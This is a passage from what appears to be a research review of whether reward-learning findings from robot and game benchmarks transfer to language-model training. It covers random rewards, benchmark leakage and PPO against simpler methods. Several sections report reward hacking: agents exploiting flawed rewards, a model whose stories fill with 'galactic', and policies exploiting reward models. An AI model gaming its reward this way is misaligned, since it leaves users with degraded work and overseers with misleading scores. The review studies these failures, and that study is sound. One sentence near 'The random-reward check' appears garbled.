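Shin and colleagues measured how much performance dropped without the true reward. The drop was less than 5% in ten of the 17 tasks and 20% or more in only five, including two mazes and the traffic merge. When the reward is zero, their main algorithm imitates the recordings, so competent recordings produce a competent policy. The mazes need a reward because the recordings show a ball travelling to many different places, and the algorithm can't learn which one is the goal by imitation alone.

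However, similar scores don't always mean the policies were good. With the true reward, training on the expert HalfCheetah recordings produced a score about a ninth of that from the medium recordings. The algorithm evidently learned poorly from the expert recordings whatever the reward.

Shin and colleagues then trained reward models on comparisons, using five methods to choose which comparisons to ask for. They rescaled each result so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. On the medium HalfCheetah recordings, the five methods scored between 94 and 103, but a reward of zero scored about 95, so these results provide almost no evidence about the learned rewards. On the medium maze, the methods scored between 44 and 86, and the constant rewards scored below zero. Choosing comparisons by disagreement among reward models did best on that maze, and it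 beat random selection in four of the five tasks that needed a reward.

### Pessimism and the survival instinct

Imitation can't explain every case, because some policies trained on wrong rewards do better than the recorded behaviour. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on D4RL and on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. They used three wrong rewards: zero, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On the hopper task, the resulting policies often beat both the recorded behaviour and a policy that imitated it. Some also beat policies trained on the true reward.

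Wrong rewards can still work partly because offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they treat anything missing from the recordings as likely to turn out badly. Suppose that rewards range from −1 to 1 and that each step counts 1% less than the one before, so the worst possible future is worth −100. Under the reversed reward, good hopping might earn −0.8 per step, or −80 in total. The recordings don't show what happens after a fall, so a very pessimistic algorithm values falling at nearly −100 and chooses hopping, even though the reward penalizes hopping.

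Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. It produces good behaviour only if most ways of staying within the recordings are good. If the recordings also showed a robot standing still for a reward of −0.1 per step, the agent would stand still, for a total of −10. In the medium hopper recordings, falls cut the bad episodes short and an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, so an agent that survives as long as possible will also score well.

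Removing the signal that an episode has ended, as Christiano and colleagues did, isn't enough to prevent this. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the final steps of episodes that ended in a fall, but the recordings still contained no behaviour after a fall.

The effect disappeared when the recordings lacked this bias. In HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation. For Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot, Li and colleagues also used recordings from many different policies, which contain many ways to survive. With these recordings, the true reward generally produced better policies than wrong rewards did. The effect also depended on the algorithm, as CQL, one of the five, failed almost completely on Walker2d with wrong rewards.

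### Random rewards for mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in language models. They used the same algorithm as R1-Zero to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining in mathematics, and changed only the reward rule between runs. Before this training, they measured the model's accuracy at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the gain after 300 steps.

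| Response earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced about three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Random and incorrect rewards did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. The OLMo models improved significantly only when correct answers were rewarded.

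Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model already wrote Python code and predicted its output in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It solved 60.9% of the problems when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the observed gain. Forcing the model to begin its answers with a sentence about using Python added 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

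Random rewards don't favour code over words, but they still strengthen this habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far training can change a token's probability before the model writes new responses. With a typical limit of 20%, the algorithm ignores further increases once a token has become 20% more likely, and further decreases once it has become 20% less likely. Under random rewards, a token that has risen past the upper limit tends to fall back, and one that has dropped past the lower limit tends to recover. But a token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08. Clipping sometimes pushes its probability back up but never back down, so tokens that are already likely tend to become more likely.

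When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways, the runs did not show the same rise in code use and accuracy over 650 steps. This evidence is moderately strong, because repeated runs without clipping sometimes improved or got worse by chance. Rewarding wrong answers probably works differently, since many wrong answers follow mostly correct reasoning and a response has to reach a readable final answer before it can match the rewarded one.

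### Disputed starting scores and leaked problems

Some of the gain may come from an artificially low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers reported much lower scores, and in several cases the trained model scored below the original model when the original was tested properly. Worked examples in the prompt raise some official scores, but Chandak and colleagues argue that training should at least beat this simpler method.

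A follow-up from Shao's team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports part of this criticism. An irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training, almost as much as random rewards did. The team maintains that its findings hold across prompts, although the starting score depends heavily on the prompt.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, Qwen reproduced the rest for none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

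This is strong evidence that the model had memorized many of the problems. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, written by a *Spurious Rewards* co-author, suggests that Qwen instead trained on versions of the problems with different numbers. That could explain the model's skill with similar questions, but not how it completes so many of the originals word for word.

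To test whether leaked problems explain the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Accurate rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. However, unlike MATH-500, the new problems require long decimal calculations, and the accurate reward gave partial credit for close answers while the random one was all or nothing. The experiment shows that random rewards don't help on every task, but it doesn't isolate memorization as the reason.

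Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME competition also fit Wu and colleagues' explanation. On the 2024 problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewarding correct answers added 15.3. The 2025 problems appeared after the models' training data ended, and on these, rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The test has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

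Later work has not settled the mechanism. In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and state that these gains need not reflect "genuine capability improvements". *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the model, which it links to recalling memorized answers. But it assumes part of this conclusion by treating any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked.

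Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with both explanations. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well, and derive bounds suggesting that clipping bias is too weak to teach the model anything directly. In their account, clipping makes the model's output less varied, which helps only in some circumstances. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues where random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. Because Chen and colleagues tested mainly on MATH-500, their results don't show that random rewards improve performance on new problems.

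### A starting point that already contains the answer

In both the robot and mathematics experiments, much of the information about the task was present before anyone supplied a reward, so training only had to make existing good behavior more common. The hopper recordings contained competent hopping, and the Qwen model contained a useful method and probably many of the answers.

The mechanisms differ, and so do the wrong rewards that work. A pessimistic offline algorithm can learn from a reward of zero because it still avoids behaviour missing from the recordings. The algorithm used for Qwen learns nothing when all responses to a problem earn the same reward. Shao and colleagues confirmed this by setting the probability of a random reward to zero, but every other probability they tried, from 0.001 to 0.7, worked. The outcomes may also differ in quality, since a hopper trained on a wrong reward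 does stay upright, while a model that recalls leaked answers may be no better at mathematics.

The benchmark problem *replicated in altered form*. Language models can also improve their scores without an informative reward, but the effect depends on the model family and the benchmark, and the choice of prompt may explain part of it.

### The random-reward check

Researchers can detect the problem by repeating each experiment with a random reward and keeping everything else the same. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards whenever someone evaluates an offline algorithm. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* likewise recommends such runs as "diagnostic controls". Random-reward runs can vary a lot, so one isn't enough. Researchers also need to test the untrained model fairly, using a good prompt.

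Li and colleagues also propose a score for how little a dataset depends on the reward. If $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is the lowest true return among policies trained on the three wrong rewards, the score is

$$\frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

If the best return is 100, a dataset scores 5 when the worst of these policies still gets a return of 80, and 1.25 when it gets 20. A benchmark for reward learning should have a low score.

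For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, subtracting the random-reward gain from the gain with correct answers leaves 7.7 points. Gao (2026) argues in *What Does "True Minus Random" Estimate?* that this difference still overstates the value of checking answers, because a model can also improve by learning to give its own most common answer more consistently. Rewarding the most common answer gained 27.1 points, and rewarding correct answers gained only 2.0 more. Gao's evidence comes mostly from a simple simulator in which random rewards have almost no effect, so the simulator leaves out whatever made them work for Qwen.

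The same check can work for learned reward models. Researchers would pick the winner of each training comparison at random, fit a reward model to those labels and train a policy on it as usual. In the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, a reward model trained on reversed labels made the policy much worse, so that set-up can at least distinguish a very bad reward from a useful one.

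## Features of a testbed that predicted whether a finding transferred

A random-reward run can expose a bad benchmark, but it can't show whether a sound result will carry over to language models. The cases so far allow a rough test of whether any feature of the original experiments would have predicted which findings transferred. The table lists each finding, with separate rows for narrower claims that were judged separately. The third column shows how widely the finding held in the original work, and the last rates the evidence from language models.

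| Finding | Original testbed | Where it held | Verdict for language models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can teach a task by comparing behaviour | MuJoCo, Atari | All 8 robot tasks, most of 7 games | Replicated | Strong: several projects with human judges |
| Comparisons train better than scores | MuJoCo, Atari | MuJoCo only | Did not replicate | Moderate: matched labels, but no trained policies |
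| A few thousand labels are enough | MuJoCo, Atari | All 8 robot tasks, most of 7 games | Altered form | Moderate: depends on task and starting model |
| Some tasks need demonstrations | Atari | 4 of 9 games | Altered form | Moderate: one large test, with verifiable rewards |
| Policies exploit frozen reward models | Atari | 3 of 9 games | Altered form | Weak: one controlled test, small models |
| True reward rises, then falls | Small decision problems | 19% of cases | Replicated | Strong: several methods and kinds of judge |
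| More capable policies lose true reward | Four simulators | 5 of 9 flawed rewards | Altered form for hand-written rewards, not properly tested for learned ones | Weak: mixed results |
| Trained agents exploit a flawed visible reward | Gridworlds | All 3 compared | Replicated | Moderate: one study, small models |
| Disagreement picks better questions | MuJoCo, Atari | About three quarters of tasks, but not in later Atari work | Altered form | Weak: best results used simulated judges |
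| Ensembles prevent exploitation | Gridworld | The only task tested | Altered form | Strong: several studies agree |
| A penalty for leaving the starting policy protects true reward | Sequence models, simulators | All 4 simulators | Replicated | Moderate: gains are small |
| Penalizing the occupancy measure works better | Simulators | All 4 simulators | Not properly tested | None for agents |
| Accurate reward models can train poor policies | Simulated robots | 3 of 4 tasks | Replicated | Moderate: many studies, cause unclear |
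| Uninformative rewards can still work | Recorded behaviour | 10 of 17 tasks | Altered form | Moderate: mostly one model family |

The findings that replicated are mostly broad claims that something can happen, while those that changed mostly concern how much a technique helps or when it is needed. This difference alone could explain much of why some findings transferred and others didn't, because one clear example can show that a reward model is exploitable, but the benefit of a technique depends on the rest of the experiment.

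### The starting policy and the number of steps

Several findings about how a policy discovers good behaviour changed in the move to language models because these policies start out pretrained. A pretrained policy already does some things worth rewarding, so it needs fewer demonstrations and depends less on fresh labels, and even a random reward can strengthen useful behaviour.

The same feature would wrongly predict that language models avoid the gridworld failures. After training, they stepped back and forth in Boat Race just as the original agents had. The starting policy affects which behaviours a model tries, but not how much reward each one earns.

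The occupancy penalty's main advantage in the simulators can't appear when a task is a single response, so the number of steps fully explains that case. But it doesn't explain overoptimization, which occurs in both settings. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model against reward models fitted to human preferences. In counselling, its score on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end of training, while its score from the reward model kept rising. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". Reward hacking also occurred when the counselling model trained over several turns with a simulated user.

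### The reward models, the proxy and the labels

Reward models with the same pretrained parent tend to share its mistakes, which helps explain why ensembles protected language models less than gridworld agents. The evidence for this is unusually direct, because Eisenstein and colleagues varied whether the reward models shared a parent while keeping the task the same. But a shared parent doesn't explain the results on choosing which questions to ask. Dwaracherla and colleagues succeeded with reward models that shared almost everything, and Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit in Atari, where the reward models had no pretrained parent.

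Larger policies lost true reward in some simulators but not in Gao and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the simulators used hand-written proxies, which are more likely than learned ones to contain a specific loophole. However, true reward rose and then fell with both kinds of proxy. Developers' reasons for dropping the KL penalty also depend on how accurate the check is, not on who or what wrote it.

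Simulated labels help explain why two findings held up less well in language models. Comparisons may have lost their advantage over scores because people rated on a five-point scale, whereas the scores in MuJoCo came from a program and varied widely. Ensembles looked better with simulated judges, whose errors were random, than with people, who share consistent preferences. But the source of the labels mattered little for the broadest findings. Robots learned from comparisons made by either people or programs, and true reward fell under both human and simulated judges.

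### Consistency within the original benchmark

The best predictor of transfer was whether a finding had already varied between tasks in the original work. Choosing questions by disagreement is the clearest case. It was unreliable across robot tasks and Atari games, and its results in language models were mixed too. The advantage of comparisons over scores followed the same pattern, having appeared in MuJoCo but never in Atari.

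An effect that varies between similar tasks probably depends on some condition that researchers haven't identified, and that condition may be absent in language model training. An effect that is consistent across those tasks has at least held up under some changes.

If this feature is used to predict full replication for findings that held in nearly all the original tasks, and a changed or failed result for the others, it gets ten of twelve rows right. This counts three robot tasks out of four as nearly all. It leaves out the ensemble result, which came from a single gridworld, and the occupancy penalty, which has no language-model result. One error is the claim about a few thousand labels, which held widely in the original tasks but changed in language models. The other is the rise and fall of true reward, which occurred in only 19% of the small decision problems but replicated. That percentage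 came from randomly drawn rewards, so it may be a poor guide to the proxies that developers use.

### PPO and simpler methods in RLHF

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm provides a separate test, because none of these findings concerns it. Policy gradients make an action more likely when its outcome is better than expected. Control researchers held that they need PPO's additions to learn reliably. A single outcome is a noisy measure of an action, because later actions and chance also affect it. PPO therefore trains a critic, or value network, that predicts the future reward from each state. It also clips its updates to prevent large changes to the policy.

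With no discount on future reward, PPO usually estimates the advantage of an action at step $t$ as

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l \left[r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\right],$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode, $r$ is the reward at each step, $V$ is the critic's prediction and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a response eventually earns 1, and the critic predicts 0.6 before a token and 0.7 after it. With $\lambda$ at 0, the token's advantage is 0.1, the change in the prediction. With $\lambda$ at 1, it is 0.4, the final reward minus the first prediction. A low $\lambda$ reduces noise but relies more on the critic, including its errors.

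These features lead to conflicting predictions about how useful PPO should be in RLHF. PPO should be less useful because a pretrained policy puts most of its probability on a few tokens, which should make its updates less noisy, and because there is only one response to score. Consistency suggests the opposite, because the critic's advantage holds across a broad range of control tasks. *Learning Without Critics?* (De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO on five control tasks, with ten runs per method, against several critic-free methods, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used for R1-Zero. PPO did much better on every task except CartPole, a short pole-balancing task.

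Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) ran the language-model test in *Back to Basics*. They trained Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) to summarize Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia and Llama (7 billion parameters) to hold helpful and harmless conversations. For each task and starting model, all the reinforcement learning methods used the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses with reference responses from the datasets.

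Vanilla policy gradient keeps the critic but sets $\lambda$ to 1 and removes clipping. REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and replaces the critic with a running average of past rewards. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, draws several responses to each prompt and subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. If the rewards for four responses are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first response has an advantage of 2 and the others each have an advantage of −0.67.

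| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Conversation, Pythia | Conversation, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Every simpler method had a higher win rate than PPO. RLOO's lead is partly due to its use of four responses per prompt. The gap on Llama may also be partly due to a poor PPO run, since PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO.

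Tests of PPO's separate parts are more convincing. Reward fell steadily as Ahmadian and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. They attribute these results to starting from a pretrained model, but in every run the model also wrote a single response and received a reward at the end, so either feature could be responsible. The prediction based on consistency, the feature that fitted the table best, was wrong.

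### Long reasoning

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before an answer, which lengthens the task without introducing new situations from outside. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that with PPO's usual settings on such tasks, a model's answers became much shorter at the start of training and its mathematics scores fell.

Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses and gives unfinished ones low scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise as a response nears completion, even when the reasoning hasn't improved. As a result, early tokens get too much credit, and the language model learns to finish sooner.

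The other choice, setting $\lambda$ to 0.95, came from MuJoCo and Atari, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. When a language model's only reward comes at the end of its response, the signal reaching a token 100 places earlier is multiplied by 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.006. Yuan and colleagues trained the critic before the policy and used a $\lambda$ of 1 for the critic's targets. These changes raised the score on AIME problems from 5.6 to 49.0.

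So the critic could still be useful, although the settings inherited from control were not. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) likewise attributes the instability to how developers update the policy. It also notes that several recent reasoning and agentic systems use no critic. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a later method, VAPO, that adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of each response.

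### Agents that act over many turns

An agent that browses a shop or repairs software sees the result of each action before it chooses the next one. This is much closer to a control problem, and the critic regains some of its advantage. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In two of five set-ups, the final average rewards of GRPO and ordinary PPO were within 0.01 points of each other. In the other three, only GRPO's training collapsed. Removing the KL penalty or changing how GRPO scaled its rewards did not prevent the collapse.

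Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) varied both the starting model and the task in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, which makes their comparison more useful. Their agents explored text adventure games. The smaller game had two rooms and a four-step quest, and the larger had four rooms, twice as many objects and an eight-step quest. The table gives the percentage of games completed.

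| Qwen model and game | Before training | GRPO | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, smaller game | 15 | 18 | 51 | 88 |
| 1.5B, larger game | 1 | 2 | 0 | 59 |
| 7B, smaller game | 65 | 79 | 97 | 98 |
| 7B, larger game | 28 | 36 | 47 | 72 |

RLOO, the method that did best in RLHF, matched PPO only in the smaller game, and only when it started from a good model. This is expected if both the starting policy and the number of steps affect whether a finding transfers. The larger game was also harder in other ways, so its length may not be the only reason RLOO didn't match PPO there.

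Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, ran the same comparison on control tasks and language models. Over more than 1,200 training runs, they varied the batch size, which is the number of attempts used for each update. A large batch averages out noise without a critic. If $c$ measures how well a method's average update points in the right direction and $\nu$ measures its noise, the expected alignment of an update from $B$ attempts is roughly

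$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A critic usually lowers $\nu$, but its errors can also lower $c$, and increasing the batch size cannot correct that. On HalfCheetah, GRPO's $\nu$ rose from 144 with five-step episodes to 4,032 with 200-step episodes. If $c$ is 1, a batch of 1,024 gives an alignment of 0.94 for the five-step episodes and 0.45 for the 200-step episodes.

The training results followed this pattern. On Pendulum, a pole-swinging task, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at a batch size of 4 for five-step episodes, 256 for 25-step episodes and 65,536 for 200-step episodes. In single-response mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version at 1,024. For agents using a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, but the methods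 tied at 2,048.

These results help separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the starting policy. In five-step control tasks, GRPO soon managed without a critic even though its small network had no pretraining. In long terminal tasks, a critic helped a pretrained model when attempts were scarce. But the terminal result comes from one training run per setting, and Wei and colleagues warn that their mathematics and terminal tasks differ in more than length.

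Some developers who train agents for long tasks have also chosen PPO, although their evidence is less controlled. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks in which an attempt could run to 300 turns or more, though many were much shorter. PPO raised the model's success rate on a standard benchmark from 49.4% to 64.0%. An earlier GRPO run had reached 51.7%, but they evaluated it only after 10 and 20 steps, too early for a fair comparison.

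The benefit may come from assigning credit to individual steps rather than from the critic itself. *TRACE* (2026) estimates the value of each turn without training a critic. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a difficult search benchmark rose from 7.2 to 35.6.

### Other control findings that may return

Language-model agents are already starting to need demonstrations or more frequent rewards again. When Wang and Ammanabrolu rewarded an agent for software repairs only if every test passed, its success rate rose only from 4% to 4.2%. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed raised it to 22%. Like an Atari agent that never scores, the agent with the all-or-nothing reward had too few rewards to learn from.

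Demonstrations helped in the text games too. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 85% on the smaller game after 60 demonstrations and 400 practice episodes, compared with 54% after 1,000 episodes without demonstrations. Pretraining had reduced the need for demonstrations on single mathematics problems, but the model still needed them for these longer tasks.

The occupancy penalty is also a good candidate to return. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains from multi-turn training mainly to recovering from errors and carrying out long tasks, not to consistently better single actions. Two agents could therefore take similar actions at each step and still reach very different situations. Penalties on actions fell short in such cases in the simulators. No experiment has yet compared occupancy and action penalties on a language-model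 agent.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Fourteen rows is a small sample, and the rows are not independent because the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues contribute to several of them. The six features also came from looking at the results, which makes a good fit easier to find. Random guessing would get at least ten of twelve verdicts right about 2% of the time, but the best of six independent sets of random guesses would do so about 11% of the time. Small changes in what counts as consistent or altered would also change the score.

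Unpublished null results could distort both sides of the table. If researchers left out control tasks where a method failed, the original findings look more consistent than they were. If others found that a technique didn't help language models and never published the result, the replication rate looks too high. A better test would record a prediction for each feature before the language-model experiment and then change only that feature, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with the pretrained models from which they fine-tuned their reward models.
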